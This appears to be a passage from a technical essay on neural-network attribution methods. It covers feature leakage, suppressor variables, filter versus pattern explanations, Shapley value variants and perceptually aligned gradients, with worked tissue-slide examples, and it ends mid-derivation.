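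The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent converges in that limit, it converges to a max-margin classifier. The margin of a classifier with output $f(x)$ is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over all possible examples, and a max-margin classifier has the largest margin possible for weights of a fixed total size.

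If $\eta<1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. This holds for every input, wherever its signal is. The theorem does not establish that training must converge, or that no other max-margin classifier exists. The network has a single output, so a logit shift cannot cause this gradient pattern.

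The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. A positive example has a 1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere, such as

$$x=(0,0,1,0,0,\;0,0,0,0,0)$$

A negative example has −1 instead of 1. The classifier in the proof needs only two different hidden units. With $s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$, its output is

$$f(x)=c\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(1+s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\big],\qquad c=\frac{1}{4\sqrt6}\approx0.10$$

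For $s$ between −1 and 1, this equals $2cs$. Every positive example has $s=1$ and every negative example has $s=-1$, so the classifier is always right. The output depends on the input only through $s$, so its gradient is the same for all of the first five numbers and zero for the other five:

$$\nabla f(x)\propto(1,1,1,1,1,\;0,0,0,0,0)$$

At exactly $s=1$, one of the ReLUs is at its corner, which affects the length of the gradient but not its direction. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with 10,000 hidden units after ordinary training. A linear model must also have this gradient, because its gradient is the same for every input.

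A network with hidden units could avoid the leakage by having a separate detector for each position:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-t)\big],\qquad 0<t<1$$

In the example above, only the detector for the third position is active, so only $x_3$ has a nonzero gradient. But each detector helps with only a fifth of the examples. With the same total weight, this design has a margin below 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the network that adds the five numbers. Maximising the margin therefore favours combining evidence from all five positions.

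Pooling makes the network more fragile. Lowering each of the first five numbers by slightly more than 0.2 makes $s$ negative and flips the prediction, whereas the separate detectors with $t=0.5$ tolerate any change below 0.5. This may be one reason robust training reduces leakage.

### Local sensitivity and the evidence in one image

The gradient's equal entries are correct, because lowering $x_1$ by a small amount in the pooled network reduces the log-odds exactly as much as lowering $x_3$ by the same amount. But only $x_3$ contains evidence in this example. The other four are already zero, and setting $x_3$ to zero reduces the log-odds to zero.

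An auditor who asks why the network labelled a slide as tumour usually wants to know what evidence is on that slide. The gradient also marks regions where evidence would matter if it were there. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but argue that it makes an attribution map misleading, because a viewer would assume the lines in the null block are relevant.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives credit only to $x_3$, but this works only because zero happens to mean that there is no evidence. If someone added 1 to all ten numbers and adjusted the network's offsets to match, the input would become $(1,1,2,1,1,\;1,1,1,1,1)$ and the predictions would stay the same, but gradient times input would give each of the four uninformative positions half as much credit as the third. BlockMNIST has a similar problem, because its null block contains lines rather than blank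 space.

Some of the leakage even belongs to the correct decision rule. Suppose each of the ten numbers also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives the gradient of the true log-odds for each of the first five positions:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log\frac{p(y=+1\mid x)}{p(y=-1\mid x)}=\frac{a_i+b_i}{\sigma^2},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^5e^{x_j/\sigma^2}},\quad b_i=\frac{e^{-x_i/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^5e^{-x_j/\sigma^2}}$$

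Here $a_i$ is the probability that the signal is in position $i$ for a positive example, and $b_i$ is the same probability for a negative one. The other five positions have zero gradient. The table compares the possible maps for the example above, using $\sigma=0.5$ for the true log-odds and the class score.

| Map | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Positions 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network, scaled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
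| Separate detectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True log-odds gradient | 3.75 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Score of the positive class | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |

Even a perfect classifier would therefore have gradients in the four positions without a signal, 28 per cent as large as the one in the third position. If the example were negative, its signal would most likely be in one of those four positions, so a lower value there makes a negative label more plausible. The pooled network exaggerates this effect so much that all five positions look equally important.

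Unlike the leaky gradient, the class score is small everywhere, because the example lies close to a peak of the density for positive examples. Leakage therefore comes from the decision rule, whose shape depends on where evidence appears across the whole dataset. It does not show the class density, but it is not simply an error either.

### Why gradient descent pools evidence

Later theory suggests that gradient descent can produce this kind of pooling in networks of finite size. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks on data that form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and each example is a centre plus normally distributed noise. One class might contain several clusters, as a tumour class might contain several kinds of tumour.

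They proved that each hidden unit's weight vector converges to a nearly equal average of the cluster centres, so the network doesn't learn a separate unit for each cluster. The proof covers gradient descent over a finite number of steps from small initial weights, with only the first layer trained. It also confirms, in this setting, Min and Vidal's conjecture that the weights converge to such an average.

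Li and colleagues studied robustness. In $d$ dimensions, a change of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to make the averaged network misclassify an input, while the best possible network withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt d$. The result also matters for attribution maps, because the gradient of a two-layer ReLU network is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of its active units. If each weight vector is an average of several cluster centres, the gradient for an example from one cluster also contains the centres of others, which is feature leakage.

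The two theories differ in their assumptions. In the simplified BlockMNIST data, the positive and negative signals at a given position are exact opposites rather than vectors at right angles. The theorem for this data describes an infinitely wide network at the end of training. Neither theory's result covers a deep ResNet trained on photographs. Li and colleagues observed averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they expect it to take more complicated forms in practice.

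They also proved that more detailed labels prevent the averaging. A network trained to identify the cluster, rather than only the class, learns the individual centres, and its outputs can be combined into a classifier with the best possible robustness. This suggests testing whether averaging causes the leakage in BlockMNIST by training the network to name both the digit and its position. If it does, the gradients on the null block should shrink.

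### Later measurements of leakage

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, reproduced the leakage on BlockMNIST with Integrated Gradients. They measured it as the average length of the null block's attribution vector, so zero means no leakage.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12 |
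| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02 |
| Adversarial, multi-step attacks | 2.313 | 98.97 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 3.461 | 94.56 |
| Curvature penalty | 4.258 | 98.48 |
| Penalty on the gradient of $A$ | 2.259 | 93.05 |

Adversarial training with multi-step attacks reduced leakage by 37 per cent. This is a smaller reduction than the pictures from 2021 suggest, in which robust networks seemed to mark only the digit. The leakage score also depends on the scale of the outputs, so a network with smaller logits would have a lower score even if its maps looked the same. Dividing the score by the attribution on the digit block would correct for this.

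The last row is the method Yang and colleagues proposed, which penalises the gradient of $A=\log\sum_je^{f_j}$, the network's implied log density of inputs up to a constant. They take the result as evidence that a smoother density makes the network rely less on irrelevant features. But $A$ does not affect the prediction, so if they computed the attributions from logits, as their definition suggests, some of the improvement may come from removing a shift shared by all the logits rather than from changing the decision rule. Computing the same score from the log-odds would separate these two effects.

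*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, found similar leakage of 3.597 in an ordinary network. Editing the weights of selected layers with the help of one cleaned image reduced the leakage to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 99.03 per cent.

This paper defines leakage differently. Yang and colleagues hold that the network uses the null block as part of its evidence, whereas Shah and colleagues concluded that predictions depend only on the digit. The 2021 check supports this older view for labels, since blanking the null block changed almost none of them. But a very confident network can keep the same label while its log-odds change considerably. Occluding parts of the null block also changed the output, which would not happen if the network ignored that block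 completely.

Comparing the log-odds before and after blanking the null block would show how much the network relies on it. On a tissue slide, where a tumour can be almost anywhere, an auditor could instead replace a marked region with ordinary healthy tissue. If the log-odds hardly change, the mark may reflect tumours on other slides.

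## Features that help a classifier but carry no class information

Altering part of a slide and measuring the change in the log-odds shows whether a network uses that part, but not whether the part is related to the disease. A classifier can depend heavily on a feature that is statistically independent of the class, called a suppressor variable, because it helps cancel noise in another feature. The gradient then describes the decision rule correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence that the feature is related to tumours.

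### How an uninformative feature improves predictions

Suppose $x_1$ measures how dark the nuclei on a slide are, and $x_2$ how dark the connective tissue around them is. Tumour nuclei are darker than healthy ones, but a strong stain darkens everything. Connective tissue has the same range of darkness in both classes. Let $y$ be $+1$ for tumour and $-1$ for healthy tissue, and let $\eta$ be the strength of the stain:

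$$x_1=y+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about a slide's diagnosis, and the stain makes $x_1$ an unreliable guide to it. But $x_1-x_2=y$, so a linear classifier with weights $(1,-1)$ classifies every slide correctly.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more realistic version in which the two features share only part of their noise. With variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8, their model is

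$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}y+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The classes are equally common and have the same covariance, so the true log-odds are linear. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the class means, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$:

$$\log\frac{p(y=+1\mid x)}{p(y=-1\mid x)}=(\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x=\frac{2}{0.36}\,(x_1-0.8\,x_2)$$

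The best weights are therefore proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. Subtracting $0.8\,x_2$ reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises accuracy from 84.1 per cent with $x_1$ alone to 95.2 per cent with both features. A classifier using only $x_2$ would be right half the time.

The darkness of the connective tissue, $x_2$, helps to identify tumours once the darkness of the nuclei, $x_1$, is known. A slide with $x_1=0.5$ has a 73 per cent chance of showing a tumour if $x_2$ is unknown. The chance is 94 per cent if the connective tissue has average darkness, $x_2=0$, but only 2 per cent if $x_2=1.5$, because the strong stain that darkened the connective tissue also explains the dark nuclei.

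The log-odds gradient is $(5.56,-4.44)$ on every slide. An auditor might wrongly conclude from it that pale connective tissue is a sign of cancer. Any theorem that an optimal classifier's gradient contains only class information must therefore assume that there is no shared noise of this kind. Looking only at the largest entries does not protect against this mistake either. If the noise in $x_1$ had three times the standard deviation of the noise in $x_2$, the suppressor would get 2.4 times the weight of the informative feature.

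*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the prediction may wrongly infer that sex influences the disease.

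In models that predict what a person is seeing from brain scans, a small volume of brain with no information about the stimulus can get a large weight because it helps cancel noise it shares with other volumes (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). A volume that does carry information may get a weight of zero if another volume carries the same information and training penalises large weights.

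### The filter and the pattern

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models in brain imaging. It separates the filter, the weight vector that extracts the class from the features, from the pattern, the direction in which the features change with the class. In the first tissue example, where the stain is the only noise and affects both features equally, the filter is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$. If the stain affected connective tissue twice as strongly, so that $x_2=2\eta$, the filter would become $(1,-0.5)$ but the pattern would stay the same. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues conclude that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights.

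Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the features turns a filter into a pattern:

$$a=\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w,\qquad a_j=\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\,w^{\top}x)$$

Each entry measures how a feature varies together with the model's output. Haufe's formula uses the covariance of all the data pooled, which includes the difference between the classes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

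Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues' formula for the pattern matches the within-class covariance, $\Sigma$, which gives $(0.36,0)$. The suppressor gets zero with either covariance matrix, because the two differ only in the variance of $x_1$.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because anyone with labelled slides could calculate it without the classifier. The optimal weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, so multiplying them by $\Sigma$ gives the difference between the class means, up to a scale factor.

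For a classifier with other weights, the pattern can be wrong about both the model and the data. A network with weights $(1,0)$ has the pattern $(2,0.8)$. The pattern's entry for connective tissue is nonzero because the tissue's darkness varies with that of the nuclei, even though the network doesn't use the tissue and it carries no information about the class. A network that cancels only part of the noise, with weights $(1,-0.5)$, has the pattern $(1.6,0.3)$. Weight decay or limited training data could easily produce such a network.

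### Which attribution methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived what common methods, including LIME and SHAP, return for the optimal classifier. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

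Shapley values depend on how the unknown features are filled in. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them from their distribution given the known features.

The table shows the results for a slide with $x=(2,1)$, using $x_1-0.8\,x_2=1.2$ as the output. The accuracy figures are for all slides.

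| Method | Nuclei, $x_1$ | Connective tissue, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros | 2 | −0.8 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 2 | −0.8 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| Smallest change that flips the decision | −0.73 | +0.59 |
| Accuracy lost by setting the feature to zero | 45 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature between slides | 45 points | 17 points |
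| Pattern | 1.36 | 0 |

LIME approximately reproduces the gradient because the model is linear. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of one feature, also slope with the suppressor, $x_2$. Marginal plots, or M-plots, show the average output among real inputs with a given value of the feature, and they are flat for the suppressor. FIRM measures how much that average varies, so it gives the suppressor a score of zero. The average stays constant because slides with dark connective tissue also tend to have dark nuclei, and the two effects on the output cancel exactly.

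Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out that the methods that return zero all use statistics of the training data. A method that has only the network and one slide cannot determine whether connective tissue differs between the classes, because the weights $(1,-0.8)$ are compatible with many data distributions, including some in which it does.

A method can use the data and still credit the suppressor $x_2$. Conditional Shapley values do this even though they account for the correlation between features, because $x_2$ improves the prediction once $x_1$ is known. For Shapley values that divide up $R^2$, the share of variance a model explains, the result depends on the calculation. With a single model, the published shortcut multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the class, so $x_2$ gets zero because that correlation is zero. With a separate least-squares model for each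 set of features, adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.74, and $x_2$ gets half of the gain.

Removing the suppressor makes the prediction worse, so a pixel-removal test can give a lower score to an attribution map that assigns the suppressor no importance.

### Learning a pattern for every unit

Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model. For a unit with inputs $x$ and output $y=w^{\top}x$ before the ReLU, the pattern is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Since the ReLU discards negative outputs, the unit only has to cancel noise when its output is positive. They therefore estimated a separate pattern for that case:

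$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb E_+[xy]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[y]}{w^{\top}\mathbb E_+[xy]-w^{\top}\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[y]}$$

Here $\mathbb E_+$ is the average over inputs for which $y$ is positive. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with $a_+$ in place of each unit's weights and returns a picture of the signal the network supposedly detected. PatternAttribution instead uses the entry-by-entry product of $w$ and $a_+$ and returns a heat map of contributions. Estimating the patterns for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each map takes one backward pass.

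To test the learned patterns, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's inputs and tried to predict the unit's output from the remainder. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was not much better than using random directions. The learned patterns left much less information about the output in the remainder. This is good evidence that weights and patterns differ in a trained image network as well as in toy examples.

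They also replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their mean colour, starting with the patches that each map ranked highest. The network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's ranking. A version with a single linear pattern per unit, the most direct extension of the 2014 method, performed poorly. But a pixel-removal test can't show whether a map leaves out suppressors.

Patterns for single units do not always combine into a correct pattern for the whole network. Suppose two hidden units compute $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, and the output is $h_1-1.8\,h_2$, which is again $x_1-0.8\,x_2$. The output's pattern over the hidden units is $(1,0)$, so all the credit goes to $h_1$. The pattern of $h_1$ over the inputs is $(0.61,0.39)$, because this unit partly measures connective tissue. Without ReLUs, both PatternNet and PatternAttribution would therefore give the suppressor 39 per cent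 of the credit, but none if the same function were a single layer.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) note that both methods have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with known suppressors. This may be partly because the zero is lost between layers.

### A local pattern for nonlinear classifiers

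Gjølbye and colleagues proposed PatternLocal, which calculates one pattern for the whole network around the input in question:

1. Simplify the image $x_\star$, for example by dividing it into larger patches called superpixels. Let $h(x)$ be the simplified version of any image $x$.
2. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ to the network's behaviour near $x_\star$, using LIME or a similar method.
3. Apply this linear model to the training images to get $\tilde y=w^{\top}h(x)$, and weight each image by its closeness to $x_\star$.
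4. Return the weighted covariance between each simplified feature and $\tilde y$, divided by the variance of $\tilde y$ plus a constant $\lambda$ that stabilises the estimate:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[h(x),\tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y]+\lambda}$$

The subscript $\Pi$ marks the weighting by closeness. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task rather than the network.

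Their toy example has two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, and noise $d$. The features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the class is positive when $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the noise:

$$f(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$$

For $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient is $(1,2,1)$, which gives $x_3$ the same attribution as $x_1$. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance of the data gives $(1,2,0)$.

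This zero was published as a result for any circular neighbourhood, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so the result holds only when the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose all three hidden quantities have variance 1 and points are weighted by closeness on a normal curve. Then $x_3$ gets 29 per cent as much credit as $x_1$ when the curve's standard deviation is 1, and 54 per cent when it is 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the correlation in the weighted data disappears and the pattern comes to point in the same direction as the gradient. A user therefore has to choose between explaining locally and removing suppressors.

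XAI-TRIS provides images for testing such methods. Each image in the 2025 experiments is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two simple block shapes in noise. In the linear task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In a second task, both shapes appear and the class depends on the combination of their signs. In a third, the shapes vary in position and rotation. The noise is either independent for each pixel or smoothed across the image. Smoothing creates suppressors because background pixels then share noise with pixels in the shape.

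Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with other attribution methods on networks that were at least 90 per cent accurate. They measured how far a map's importance would have to move to match the shape, and what share of it lay outside the shape. PatternLocal was clearly best on the second task. On the third task with smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. Edge detectors use only the image, not the network, so they can't explain the network's decision. Their success on sharp-edged shapes shows that a map can easily score well by following the test image, a problem that the same group also studied with watermarks.

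On a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, while PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's. However, the researchers had tuned every method's settings on validation images with known answers. A hospital has no such answers for real slides, so it would have to choose the neighbourhood size and $\lambda$ some other way.

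PatternLocal also needs enough representative training images close to the one being explained, and an outside auditor may not have access to them. It compares the patch at the same position across images, which suits brain scans taken from a standard angle. On tissue slides, where nuclei can be anywhere, the covariance between one patch and the output may mean very little.

### What importance should mean

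Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class:

$$X_j\text{ is important}\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it depends only on the data. It matches how people use attribution maps. If a map highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, researchers will discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. If the region only cancels noise, they will be wrong, even if the map describes the model accurately. The condition also makes testing possible, because people who generate artificial data know which features satisfy it.

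The condition considers one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. In the toy example for PatternLocal, the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about the class. By this definition, none of the three features is important, although together they determine the class completely. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems need a clearer definition. They add that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the class, and that it is unclear how much importance a weakly associated one should get.

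The opposing view is that an explanation must show which inputs the classifier uses. In the tissue example, suppose a hospital changes a chemical, and this darkens connective tissue by 1 on every slide but leaves the nuclei unchanged. The optimal network would then miss 37 per cent of tumours instead of 5. An auditor could see this dependence on connective tissue in the gradient, but not in a map that assigns the tissue zero.

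A similar dispute exists about Shapley values. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. Supporters of interventional values consider that nonzero value an error, citing the Dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for any feature that never changes the output.

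Chen and colleagues illustrate faithfulness to the model with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows from the definition, because in a linear model with weights $\beta$ and feature averages $\mu$, the interventional value $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly the amount the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average. The example is still good, because changing a feature that the bank's model ignores cannot help the applicant.

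Chen and colleagues argue that explanations should sometimes be true to the data, and their example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also credited genes the Lasso had left out. This helps a biologist, who wants to find the genes that affect the response, whichever ones the Lasso used. But Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, can itself include genes that a Lasso would leave out. A researcher could therefore choose a suitable model and learn about the data from explanations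 that are true to that model.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a source of controversy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews two positions. Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all purposes because, they say, conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional ones depend on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. A compromise keeps the interventional calculation but fills in only realistic combinations. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that conditional values require estimates of how the features depend on one another, which are hard to obtain.

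The two disputes overlap, but "true to the data" means different things in them:

| Criterion | A suppressor that the model uses | A correlated feature that the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | Credit | No credit |
| Conditional Shapley values | Usually some credit | Usually some credit |
| Association requirement | No credit | Credit allowed if it is associated with the class |
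| Pattern | No credit if the weights cancel the noise exactly | Credit if it varies with the output |

An auditor who wants to know which rule a network follows needs an attribution map that shows the suppressor, because the suppressor is part of the rule. The requirement that highlighted features be associated with the class is more convincing as a limit on what people may conclude from the map. The auditor can report that the network uses connective tissue, but needs labelled slides to find out whether connective tissue differs between tumour and healthy samples.

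### Directions inside a network

Researchers now face the same choice between a filter and a pattern when they look for a concept's direction in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce. They can train a linear probe, a small classifier that detects the concept, and use its weights as a filter. Or they can compute a pattern, the difference of means, by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

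In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used such directions to stop an image classifier from relying on an unwanted concept. During training, they penalised changes in the classifier's output along the concept's direction. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds after training only on pictures of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They found that the difference of means worked better than the probes they tested for removing the classifier's reliance on the background.

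The two-feature model suggests why, if we treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as activations and $y$ as the unwanted concept. The probe's direction is $(1,-0.8)$, and an output that doesn't change along it must be proportional to $0.8\,x_1+x_2$, which still predicts the concept with 68 per cent accuracy. The difference of means is $(2,0)$, and an output that doesn't change along it can depend only on $x_2$, which is independent of the concept.

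A weakness of the difference of means is that it includes anything else that differs between the two groups of images. Fel and colleagues avoided this by showing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds. With ordinary photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the direction would have included differences between the birds as well as between the backgrounds.

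## What robust training changes

Adversarial training visibly changes a classifier's gradients. The gradient for a photograph of an animal looks mostly like static in an ordinary network, but like a rough drawing of the animal in a robust one. Researchers call such drawing-like gradients perceptually aligned.

Srinivas and colleagues trace the observation to Tsipras and colleagues, who noticed it in adversarially trained networks. Kaur and colleagues named the effect and also found it in networks smoothed with random noise, so it does not depend on adversarial training. Santurkar and colleagues then used robust classifiers to generate crude images by activation maximisation. Robust classifiers can also remove noise from pictures and fill in missing parts, although they are trained only to predict correct labels.

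The effect of robust training seems to support both readings of an attribution map. Robust gradients appear to lie closer to boundary normals, and they highlight the informative block of a BlockMNIST image more selectively, as a description of the decision rule should. But if a gradient map shows a recognisable tumour, an auditor could equally conclude that the network has learned what tumours look like.

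### Realistic and unrealistic changes to an image

Setting pixels at random almost always produces static, so real images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Theorists often model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The tangent space at an image $x$ contains the directions in which $x$ can change slightly without leaving the surface. Let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto this space, and $P_x^{\perp}$ the matrix that keeps only the part perpendicular to it.

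Srinivas and colleagues explain perceptual alignment by off-manifold robustness, which means being less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes that stay on it. For an output $f$ and random noise $u$, they measure it by the ratio

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+P_x^{\perp}u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

A low ratio means that the unrealistic part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. They also define on-manifold gradient alignment, using the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

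$$\rho_2=\frac{\lVert\nabla f-P_x\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

Their first theorem states that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size approaches zero. For small noise $u$, the output changes by approximately $\nabla f^{\top}u$. If each entry of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. With only the off-manifold noise, the average is $\sigma^2\lVert P_x^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves $\lVert P_x^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2 / \lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$.

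Suppose the slides in the two-feature tissue example also have the border pixel that is always black. The tangent space then consists of the nucleus size and stain strength directions. A network with log-odds $2x_1+3x_3$, where $x_3$ is the border pixel, has the gradient $(2,0,3)$. The gradient's squared length is 13, and 9 of that lies off the manifold, so both ratios are $9/13$, or about 0.69.

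The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, and it doesn't explain why robust training should lower the ratio. Most robust training methods treat all directions alike. A gradient-norm penalty, for instance, adds up the on-manifold and off-manifold parts with equal weight:

$$\ell+\lambda\lVert P_x\nabla f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert P_x^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2$$

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ breaks the symmetry. In the example, shrinking the weight on nucleus size makes the predictions worse, but the penalty can remove the weight on the border pixel without making them worse. This argument is exact for a linear model whose data lie in a flat subspace. For deep networks, they offer it as a hypothesis and rely on experiments.

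### The signal manifold

The 2021 hypothesis concerned the distribution of whole images. By 2023, Srinivas and colleagues considered the data manifold too broad, because a picture of a cat can also show a sofa, which a good classifier of cats and dogs should ignore.

A mask $m(x)$ of zeros and ones divides each image into the signal, which is the pixels it keeps, and the distractor, which is the rest. The distractor, $x\odot(1-m(x))$, must be statistically independent of the class, and the chosen mask keeps the fewest pixels that meet this condition. The signal manifold is the set of realistic variations in the signal alone.

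Their second theorem says that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that knows the true class probabilities, lie on the signal manifold. The proof starts from the gradient form of Bayes' rule, with the pooled score written out as an average of class scores:

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_jp(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

The proof treats each score as tangent to the data manifold, so any weighted sum of scores is tangent too. It also gives every class score the same part in the distractor pixels, $d(x)$, because the distractor is independent of the class. The predicted probabilities add up to one, so the distractor part of the sum is $d(x)-d(x)=0$.

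Dividing an image into signal and distractor doesn't always help. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if a dataset mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, even the background indicates the class. The whole image is then signal, so a gradient confined to the signal can highlight everything.

### A counterexample and a missing condition

The step that gives every class the same $d(x)$ fails for a suppressor variable. The connective tissue is an example, because its darkness is independent of the diagnosis but helps correct for the stain. The following argument is not in the paper.

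Take the correlated example with nuclear darkness $x_1$, tissue darkness $x_2$ and a noise correlation of 0.8. The smallest valid mask keeps $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ as the distractor, because $x_2$ alone is independent of the class. According to the theorem, the optimal gradient should be zero for $x_2$. For the slide $(0.5,0)$, the class scores are:

| Gradient at (0.5, 0) | Nuclei, $x_1$ | Connective tissue, $x_2$ |
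|---|---|---|
| Score of tumour slides | 1.39 | −1.11 |
| Score of healthy slides | −4.17 | 3.33 |
| Log-odds gradient (the difference) | 5.56 | −4.44 |

The two entries for connective tissue differ, so they do not cancel. A score is the gradient of the joint density of both features, and in that density the likely values of $x_2$ depend on $x_1$ and the class. This is true even when $x_2$ alone is independent of the class.

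Write $s$ for the signal and $d$ for the distractor, and split the class density:

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(s\mid y)+\log p(d\mid s,y)$$

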